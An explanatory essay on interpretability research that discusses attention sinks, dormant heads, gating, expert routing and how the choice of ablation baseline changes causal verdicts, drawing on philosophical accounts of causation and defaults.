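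## Can an attention head or an expert be switched off?

An ordinary attention head cannot attend to nothing. Its weights come from the softmax function, applied to a score *s* for each token it can attend to:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each attention score and divides by the total, so no weight can be zero and the weights must sum to one. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. The head therefore always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, even when that average isn't useful.

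### Idling on the first token

An attention head outputs a weighted average of tokens' value vectors, so it can get close to doing nothing by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is very small. This token can be an attention sink, which is a token that receives heavy attention whatever its meaning. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens.

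Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose value vectors are (0.1, 0), (4, 2) and (−1, 5), and the first token is the sink.

| | Weights | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (3.56, 2.05) |
| Idle | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | (0.20, 0.16) |

The idle write is about a sixteenth of the size of the active one, but it isn't zero.

In principle, a head could also write almost nothing by averaging large vectors that cancel out. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that this stops working once one token dominates. If the sink gets a share of at least 1 − ε, the write is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*, then the sink's own value vector can be no longer than

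$$\frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

In the idle row above, this limit is about 0.53, while the other two value vectors have lengths of 4.5 and 5.1.

### What happens when researchers remove idle heads?

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head dormant on a token if it adds very little to that token's residual stream, and active if it adds a lot. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on sequences of characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the first token except at triggers. Zeroing the attention layer made the copying worse than random guessing but didn't affect the other predictions.

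They found a head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing it made predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. As with the French-word neuron, what is normal for this head depends on the kind of text.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest. They suggest that such heads change the stream as little as possible "by default". They also found that, in Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B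 model.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for identifying inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed every head that a given score marked as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. These results don't show that 78% of the heads in the largest model are off.

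| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

For most models, the best score for identifying inactive heads was the size of a head's output compared with other heads in the same layer. A head can be inactive without focusing on the first token, for example if it spreads its attention over several tokens with small value vectors. A head that gives the first token 80% of its attention can still do something useful with the other 20%.

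Permanent removal does more damage. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, and found that removing those with the strongest first-token sinks barely changed MMLU accuracy. When they removed many such heads together, at a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight question-answering tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. They picked the heads by their behaviour on exam questions, so some may have been dormant there but active on ordinary prose. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that also handle sound and video, and found heads with similar sink scores whose removal had opposite effects on performance.

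The most informative experiments change what the sink contributes instead of removing the head. Fesser and colleagues did this in image models and found two kinds of sink:

| Change to the sink's value vector | Do-nothing sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary token's value |
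| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary token's value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |

By the normal-course test, a head with a do-nothing sink has a default write close to zero, as the idling account predicts. A head with a broadcast sink adds nearly the same sizeable vector to many tokens, and that vector depends little on the image, so the head's default write is that vector rather than zero. The attention map looks the same in both cases, so a researcher who zeroes a head because it "only attends to the sink" may be removing something that later layers rely on.

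### Rival explanations of sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces so many sinks because sinks prevent over-mixing. Every round of averaging makes the tokens' streams more alike, and a deep model reading a long text could lose the differences between them. Attention to a sink slows this down. As the theory predicts, small models trained on passages of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages formed many. In a model that always had a start marker in training, removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This explanation fits well with the idea that heads idle, because a head that writes nothing to a token's stream adds no information from other tokens.

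*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) treats the sink more like a volume control. Any weight on the sink shrinks the contributions of all the other tokens, so a head can write at 40% strength by giving the sink 60% of its attention. I find this the most natural reading of the evidence because it includes idling as the lowest setting and explains why many heads with strong sinks still matter.

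*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proposes that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens, which carry local sentence structure. It also finds that increasing the size of each head from 8 numbers to 128 raised the share of heads with sinks from 4% to 46%. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats sinks as an implicit bias, meaning a nearly constant addition to the output. This description fits the broadcast kind of sink better than the do-nothing kind.

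Other work explains how sinks form but not what they are for. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-token sink to the structure of causal attention, in which tokens can attend only backwards, and finds that the sink can form whatever the first token means. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but each component is absent from at least one other model that still has sinks.

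Sinks do seem to depend on softmax in at least some tasks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax head can't succeed without a sink on a task where it must act only after a trigger. A ReLU head, whose weights can be exactly zero, solved the same task without a sink. Guo and colleagues got the same result on their copying task.

### Heads with a built-in way to do nothing

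In the gpt-oss models, the learned term mentioned earlier acts as an extra score, *b*, that competes with the tokens' scores for attention. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share that goes to this extra term without scaling the remaining weights back up, so they sum to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying an ordinary head's output by

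$$g = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j} + e^{b}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and *b* is 3, then *g* is 0.16, and the head's output is 16% of its usual strength. Since *g* is always above zero, the learned term can weaken the output but can't switch the head off completely.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20B, particularly in the middle layers. It suggests that the learned term can absorb attention but has no value vector, so the model still needs the first token to add a constant.

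Gated attention has had a clearer effect. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's stream. They compared several versions in 15-billion-parameter models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses one gate per head, notes that the gate does not change the softmax weights, only how strongly the head contributes.

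| Gate on the head's output | Average gate value | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One for each number in the output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| One for each head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Confined to values from 0.5 to 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The last row is strong evidence for the idling account, because the sink remains almost unchanged when the gate can't close and becomes unnecessary when it can. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found the same pattern: gates computed from the current stream removed sinks, but gates based only on a token's position or identity did not. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence only covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that the models tested differ from those that companies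 now deploy.

In an image model, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate lets a head do nothing without a sink, but it can't supply a constant vector, so it can't replace a broadcast sink.

The shift argument also fails once a head has a gate. In an ordinary head, we can add any vector *c* to every value vector. The attention weights sum to one, so this increases the head's write by exactly *c* on every token, and a bias elsewhere can cancel it. A write of zero in the original head becomes a write of *c* in the rewritten one, so nothing in the head's equation makes zero special. In a gated head, the write increases by *g* × *c*. This varies with the gate value *g*, so no fixed bias can cancel it, and the gate gives zero a special status that softmax alone does not.

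But if the stream is zero and the gate has no bias, the gate's value is 0.5, so a closed gate isn't the head's rest state. The head writes zero in that case only because all its value vectors are zero. Closing the gate takes a strongly negative input from the rest of the network, as with a SwiGLU neuron.

### Experts: the nearest thing to a switch

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives each expert a score *z* for the current token and selects the *k* highest. *AIMER* (2026) gives the usual formula for expert *i*'s weight:

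$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{selected}} e^{z_j}} \ \text{ if selected, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The layer adds up the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its weight. An unselected expert isn't run and contributes exactly zero. Small changes to the stream leave it unselected unless its score was close to the cut-off. Experts are also usually off. Qiu and colleagues' models select 8 of 128 experts for each token, so the average expert is off for about 94% of tokens. No attention head, and no neuron in a current gated model, has an off state this clear-cut.

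The layer as a whole can't switch off, however. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) notes that *k* normally stays fixed in training and use. Even if the stream were zero and the router had no bias, so that all the scores tied at zero, the router would still have to pick *k* experts. Some layers also have an expert that is never off. The design in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) runs one shared expert on every token, alongside two that the router picks from 16.

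### Two ways to remove an expert

*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) removes experts by setting their router scores very low before selection, so the router picks other experts instead. One could also let the router choose as usual and then delete the chosen expert's output, without replacing it with another expert's.

Suppose a layer has three experts and selects two. Experts A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and their outputs, reduced to single numbers, are 10, 4 and 8.

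| | A's write | B's write | C's write | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 7.31 | 1.08 | 0 | 8.39 |
| A masked before routing | 0 | 2.49 | 3.02 | 5.51 |
| A's write deleted after routing | 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |

Masking brings in C and more than doubles B's weight. Both rows describe the layer "without A", but the intervention is on A's score in one and on A's write in the other.

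Masking and deletion also differ under the shift argument. If we add 5 to every expert's output and subtract 5 from the layer's output, the normal output stays at 8.39 and the masked output at 5.51, because the selected experts' weights sum to one. The output after deletion, however, changes from 1.08 to −2.58. Deletion therefore has the same problem as zero ablation, while masking avoids it by leaving the layer in a state that the router could produce by itself.

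Suppose the model predicts "blue" whenever the layer's output is at least 4. On Hall's account, A's write is a cause of the prediction, because deleting it lowers the output to 1.08. If we instead mask A by making its score very low, the router selects B and C. Any weighted average of 4 and 8 is at least 4, so the model still predicts "blue". But the masked run isn't a reduction, because C has gone from off to on, which is a new deviant event. Changing C's score as well doesn't give us a reduction, since the router must still fill both places. A's score is therefore not a cause of the prediction, even though it led to the write that is.

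That verdict seems reasonable if the router is like Filipa's switch, which only determined which wire lit the lamp. But it is as fragile as the verdict on the switch. We could add a variable for whether C has learned weights, with "none" as its default. The router didn't select C in the normal run, so removing C's weights changes nothing there and counts as a reduction. If we then mask A, the output is 2.49 and the prediction fails, so A's score is a cause after all.

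To apply Menzies's definition, suppose A's score is normally −1 and the other scores are as above, so that the router normally selects B and C and the output is 5.51. The model then predicts "blue" in the default world too, so nothing about A can make a difference to that prediction. For the exact output, the definition gives the opposite verdicts to Hall's. Raising A's score to its actual value of 2 makes the router select A instead of C and gives the actual output, 8.39, so the score makes a difference. Adding A's write of 7.31 while B and C are still running gives 12.82, which is neither the normal output nor the actual one, so by the 2007 definition the write makes no difference.

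## Do causal verdicts change when the baseline changes?

Ned Hall gives the example of a rock in a sealed room. To find out what the rock causes, we have to imagine the room without it, with either a vacuum or air in its place. Suppose a microphone in the room records silence. A rock-sized vacuum would collapse with a bang, so the silence depends on the rock if we compare the rock with a vacuum, but not if we compare it with air. Air seems the better choice because it normally fills the empty parts of a room.

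Zero ablation is like leaving a vacuum, and mean ablation, which keeps a component's usual output, is like leaving air. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and suggested that later components may rely on the mean as if it were a bias term. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation anyway, because it tests what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

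### One neuron, three baselines

Suppose a neuron N has an activation of 2.0 on the current input. Over a reference set, its activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The network answers "yes" if 3N − 5 is above 0, or equivalently if N is above about 1.67.

| Value of N | 3N − 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2.0 | 1 | Yes |
| Zero | −5 | No |
| Mean, 2.1 | 1.3 | Yes |
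| Resampled | 1.3 on average | Yes for about 93% of draws, no for about 7% |

The "yes" depends on N when the baseline is zero, but not when it is the mean. The cut-off of 1.67 is 1.44 standard deviations below the mean, so a single resampled value usually gives the same verdict as the mean and occasionally the same as zero.

On another input, N is 1.5 and the network answers "no". Setting N to zero leaves the answer at "no", while setting it to the mean changes the answer to "yes". So N counts as a cause under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, the reverse of the first input. On the first input, N was close to its usual value, so it can't explain why that input differs from others. On the second, N's low value explains why the network departed from its usual "yes". Mean ablation therefore suits Menzies's idea of a cause as a departure from the normal course, while zero ablation tests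 whether the network could give the same answer with N at zero.

### Lost information and inserted values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes spoofing, the harm caused by the inserted value itself, from deletion, the loss of information about the current input. An inserted value can spoof later layers by conflicting with the information other components carry. The bang in the sealed room is an example of spoofing.

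The neuron example separates the effect of deleting information from the effect of the inserted value. Fixing N at any constant deletes all the information it carries about the input. Fixing it at the mean makes the network always answer "yes", which changes about 7% of its answers, while fixing it at zero makes the network always answer "no", which changes about 93%. Since the deleted information is the same, this difference comes entirely from the inserted value.

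Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's two activations have midpoint *m*, and Δ is the other version's activation minus this one's, inserting a value *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it is, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two versions, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the other version's value. Suppose neuron N is 2.0 on a true statement and 2.4 on the false version, so *m* is 2.2.

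| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 (mean) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 11 | −11 |

On the true statement, zero ablation inserts a signal for "true" eleven times as strong as the original, rather than removing the neuron's signal as a researcher might expect. It inserts the same signal on the false statement. The mean does much better but still leans towards "true". As Ahmad and colleagues point out, the mean is neutral on average but not for each pair, and it can insert a large signal even when a pair's activations differ only slightly.

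### Comparisons in real models

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* keeps spoofing to a minimum by inserting the best constant for the task, which it defines as

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's output on input *x*, *M<sub>a</sub>*(*x*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. *D* is the set of the task's inputs. In practice, *a* starts at the component's mean, and gradient descent adjusts it from there.

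A replacement value chosen independently of the input does at least as much harm on average as *a*\*. This includes a randomly resampled value, because its expected harm is an average over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the harm of the least harmful constant. Any harm beyond that of *a*\* is therefore due to spoofing.

The paper compared baselines on the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small. In each sentence, two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name, so if John gives a drink to Mary, the answer is "Mary". Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with the one from a copy of the sentence that uses different, randomly chosen names. This tends to avoid conflicts with the rest of the sentence, but it preserves some information about the original, such as its grammar.

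| Baseline | Harm done by *a*\* as a share of this baseline's harm (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean of counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| *a*\* | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, at least 89% of the harm from zero ablation and 67% of the harm from mean ablation was spoofing. The last column shows how closely two baselines agree when ranking components by importance. The value for zero ablation is 0.590, so it changes which components look important rather than only exaggerating every component's importance by the same factor.

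Zero and mean baselines can also give the same causal verdict. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Baseline | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6% | −60.2% | −1.0% |
| Mean | −36.3% | −55.4% | −1.0% |

The differences between the rows are smaller than the variation between random samples of the data. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by only about 6%. Both baselines therefore support the verdict that these heads matter for maths. Zero may be less disruptive in Llama models because they have no biases, unlike GPT-2, but the two experiments also differ in their tasks and measures.

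Changing the baseline can change the verdict drastically when researchers ablate most of a network at once. They do this to test a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to be enough for some behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits by giving every connection outside the circuit its activation from a corrupted prompt. It then repeated the test using mean activations instead, on a task about docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions. A 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the baseline grows with the number of connections ablated.

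A circuit is therefore sufficient only relative to a state of the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists five further choices that define a test of a circuit: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, which token positions to change, whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

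The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) makes the baseline an explicit part of its tests. Besides activations from counterfactual prompts, it describes a learned constant for each component, found by up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent starting from the mean. This constant minimises the loss on the task's own text, whereas *a*\* minimises the distance from the intact model's output. If the intact model makes a mistake, a constant that corrects it counts as an improvement when measured by loss, but as damage when measured by distance from the intact model's output.

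Researchers can at least hold the baseline fixed when they compare methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses counterfactual activations for every method it tests on this benchmark. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with a second baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with means over corrupted inputs instead of zeros.

### Activations outside the usual range

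A baseline made from real activations can still be a state the network never reaches. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so no input produces it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested whether three common ways of altering a network's activations produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. The first moves activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds an activation from a long list of mostly inactive features. The third, distributed alignment search, swaps a learned part of the activation between two runs. The paper measured how far the altered activations, taken as a cloud of points, would have to move to match the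 natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural activations. This was true even of methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended, so a successful intervention isn't evidence that the activations were natural.

However, an activation can be unusual without causing an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 by patching activations at two neighbouring token positions. At layer 25, the original and replacement activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999 at both positions, where 1 means the same direction. Patching at the first position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the second had an effect of −1.4%. If the disturbance alone had produced the result, one would expect similar effects at both positions.

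This is a good control, but cosine similarity is a coarse measure. Activations from different trials in the same experiment also nearly always had cosine similarities of at least 0.997, so a value could score 0.999 and still differ from normal in a small way that strongly affects later layers.

### Self-repair

The inserted value can also change what other components do. *The Hydra Effect* found that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensates for part of the loss.

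In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair, which is how much later components compensate when a single attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is the part of the correct token's score that comes straight from the head's output. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and later components sometimes more than made up for the loss.

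Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation enlarges what remains. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, *s* is the original score, and *d* is the change in the head's direct effect, then the score changes by

$$(r - 1)\,s + r\,d$$

Take a score of 15 and a head whose direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, so that *d* is −0.5.

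| Ratio of divisors, *r* | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 |
| 1.05 | +0.23 |

In the last row, removing a helpful head raises the score. The baseline affects *r*. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, *r* was above 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating another head in the same model could raise the correct token's score even when that head's direct effect was positive.

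"Repair" suggests that components switch on in response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it is ordinary operation. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose on these core neurons and measured how much other parts of the network contributed. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later neuron or similar unit was close to a straight line:

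$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1. At the normal dose of 1, this unit contributes −0.5 and opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes +0.5 and supports the verdict, so it looks like a backup that has just become active, although its equation hasn't changed. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 52 were "counterweights" like this one and 16 reinforced the core neurons instead. Lines fitted to three doses predicted contributions at other doses within the range fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect.

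We should expect this of any intervention, since the compensation has to come from equations that were already there. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in these experiments, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies measured compensation differently.

### Main and backup name movers

The best-known case of self-repair is in the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the indirect-object task. In GPT-2-small, three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. If researchers knock these heads out, several "backup name mover" heads take over. Mueller classes this as preemption, so the main heads correspond to Assassin and the backup heads to Backup.

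In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the right name's score exceeds the other name's.

| | Margin | Direct contribution of eight backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 | 0.57 |
| Main heads removed | 2.29 | 1.68 |

Removing the main heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, or 11%. The backup heads already contribute in the intact model, but their contribution roughly triples when the main heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The 0.57 matches the backup heads' original contribution only by coincidence. Other parts of the network must therefore also support the right name.

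The baseline can determine whether a backup acts. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head is copying but preserves the information that it is copying one. The backup heads took over under mean ablation, so they must respond at least partly to information that the averaging removes. If they had instead stayed inactive whenever another head was copying any name, mean ablation would have left them inactive and made the main heads seem indispensable, whereas zero ablation would have activated them and made the main heads seem dispensable.

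Mueller warns that experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind. Removing a main head has little effect because the backups compensate, and removing a backup has little effect because the main heads are still working. Researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they could discard both. Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely idle in the intact model, its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component.

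Their solution is to remove the main heads first, then rank every other head by how much the effect of ablating it has grown. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this method scored 0.941 at picking out the known backup heads. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads damaged the model by a similar amount but gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

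Hall's account seems well suited to this case because it was meant to handle preemption. We can apply it to a simplified model in which the main heads write M and the backup heads write B towards "Mary", and the network answers "Mary" if M + B is at least 1. P is 1 if the backup heads are present in the network. The two nonzero values of B below are Gong and colleagues' measurements. The threshold and the value of M are invented, with M set so that the total matches the real margin of 2.57.

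| | M | P | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | Mary |
| Remove the main heads | 0 | 1 | 1.68 | Mary |
| Remove the backup heads | 2 | 0 | 0 | Mary |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not Mary |

The answer doesn't depend on either group alone. On Hall's account, one of them can still be a cause if the answer depends on it in a reduction, where every variable has either its actual or its default value. If the defaults of M and P are both 0, the causal verdict depends on the default of B.

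| Default of B | Reason for choosing it | Which removal gives a reduction? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent heads write nothing | Removing the backup heads | The main heads are a cause and the backup heads aren't |
| 0.57 | The usual write on such sentences | Neither | Neither group is a cause |
| 1.68 | The write when the main heads don't suppress it | Removing the main heads | The backup heads are a cause and the main heads aren't |

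Three defaults give three different verdicts, even though the equations and actual values are the same. The first verdict matches ordinary judgments about preemption. The rest test also supports it, because B is 0 when M and P are both 0.

However, this depends on treating the backup heads' absence as the default. A trained network always contains these heads, so one could equally say that P is 1 by default, just as a hospital generator is on standby by default. The rest value of B is then 1.68, and neither group is a cause, because we can no longer remove the backup heads in a reduction, and Hall doesn't count something in its default state as a cause.

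The verdicts also depend on what we are explaining. If the effect is the exact margin instead of the answer, removing either group changes the margin, so both are causes in the ordinary counterfactual sense and there is no preemption. Mueller considers the objection that networks avoid these puzzles because they are continuous, and replies that the puzzles return when there is a threshold. The answer in the simplified model depends on such a threshold.

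Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Injecting high activations into the backup heads would show that they can produce "Mary", but it would also introduce a new deviant event, which Hall's account doesn't allow in a reduction. Predicting how the model will behave after an edit requires finding every component that could produce the answer, whereas Hall wants to know which components did produce it on this occasion.

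### Is the least harmful value a default?

Air is a good replacement for the rock because it barely disturbs the rest of the room. By the same reasoning, the constant *a*\* would be a good candidate for a component's default, because it does the least harm of all the values that carry no information about the current input. On the indirect-object task, using *a*\* also produced a ranking of components closer to counterfactual ablation's than using any other constant did. Unlike counterfactual ablation, it doesn't require a researcher to design matching sentences.

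A value can be harmless without being a default. Suppose a boiler heats a house by running at full power half the time. Of all fixed settings, half power might keep the house closest to its normal temperature. But the boiler never runs at half power, and it is off when nothing switches it on.

There may also be more than one least harmful value. Suppose a neuron is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the next layer squares it. Fixing the neuron at either 1 or −1 reproduces the network's output exactly, while fixing it at the mean, 0, gives the wrong output on every input. We have no reason to call one value the default and the other deviant. Gradient descent might not find either value if it starts from the mean, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the earlier yes-or-no example, every constant above 1.67 does equally little harm to the answers.

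A less obvious difficulty is that self-repair affects which constant the search for *a*\* selects. In the simplified name-mover model, we could insert either of two constants for the main heads. Neither contributes anything towards "Mary", but the backup heads write 1.68 with the first and 0.57 with the second. Only the first gives the right answer, so the search selects it over the second. The remaining harm then measures how well the network performs without the main heads, rather than how much they contribute when they are working.

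Replacing a component's activation with *a*\*, the constant that harms performance least, gives better evidence that the component matters than that it doesn't. If even this constant damages performance on a task, the network needs information from the component that varies from input to input. If the replacement does no damage, the component may be irrelevant, have a backup, or supply a constant that the network needs, as the massive activations in Llama2-7B do.

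To call *a*\* a default, we would need a reason besides how little harm it does, such as its matching the component's rest value. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 at rest, and 0 is also the least harmful constant across many different tasks, there would be a strong case for calling 0 its default. The results from GPT-2-small suggest that *a*\* and the rest value don't coincide in this way for most of its heads and MLP layers.

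## What can be said about causes if a component has no default?

If a component's rest value differs from its least harmful constant, the component may have no default. Ned Hall has considered what causation would be like in a world where nothing has a default.

### A world of four colours

Hall imagines a cellular automaton in which every cell has one of four colours and no colour counts as "nothing happening". We have to try every other colour to find out what would have happened if a red cell had not been red. This differs from a neuron diagram, where a neuron that doesn't fire can only be dormant.

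For illustration, suppose that a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

- If all three match, the cell keeps that colour.
- If only two match, it takes the colour of the odd one out.
- If all three differ, it takes the fourth colour.

Swapping any two colours throughout this world leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule can't make any one colour the default. A row of cells that are all one colour stays that colour, whichever of the four it is, so all four colours pass the persistence test.

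Now take five neighbouring cells, A to E, which are red, red, blue, green and yellow. After one step, the middle three have the colours P, Q and R. After another step, the middle cell has the colour F. The table shows what happens for each colour of B.

| B | P | Q | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (actual) | Blue | Yellow | Red | Green |
| Blue | Red | Green | Red | Green |
| Green | Yellow | Blue | Red | Green |
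| Yellow | Green | Red | Red | Green |

F is green whatever colour B is, because B's effects on P and Q cancel out. If B had been blue, the change to P alone would have made F yellow, and so would the change to Q alone.

This could be a case of preemption, in which B produces the green cell along one route while a backup is available along the other. It could equally be a short circuit, in which B creates a threat to the green cell along one route and removes it along the other. In the poisoning stories, we used the defaults to choose a description, but here neither fits better. Hall claims that finer distinctions, such as whether something cancels a threat, mostly disappear in a world like this.

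The theories also disagree about whether B is a cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, B's being red is a cause of F's being green, because F depends on B if we hold Q at yellow. Hitchcock's thesis reduces to simple dependence when there are no defaults, so it implies that B is not a cause.

Hall suspects that the mind is more like the automaton than like a neuron diagram. A trained network has components of both kinds. An unselected expert or a ReLU neuron with a negative net bias has an off state similar to dormancy. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no such state, and rotating the axes mixes it with other coordinates, much as we can swap colours in the automaton.

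Two features of neural networks, which the automaton lacks, help us say something about causes without a default. Activations are numbers, so one value can be closer to the actual value than another, and we can measure how often each value occurs over a dataset.

### Stating the contrast

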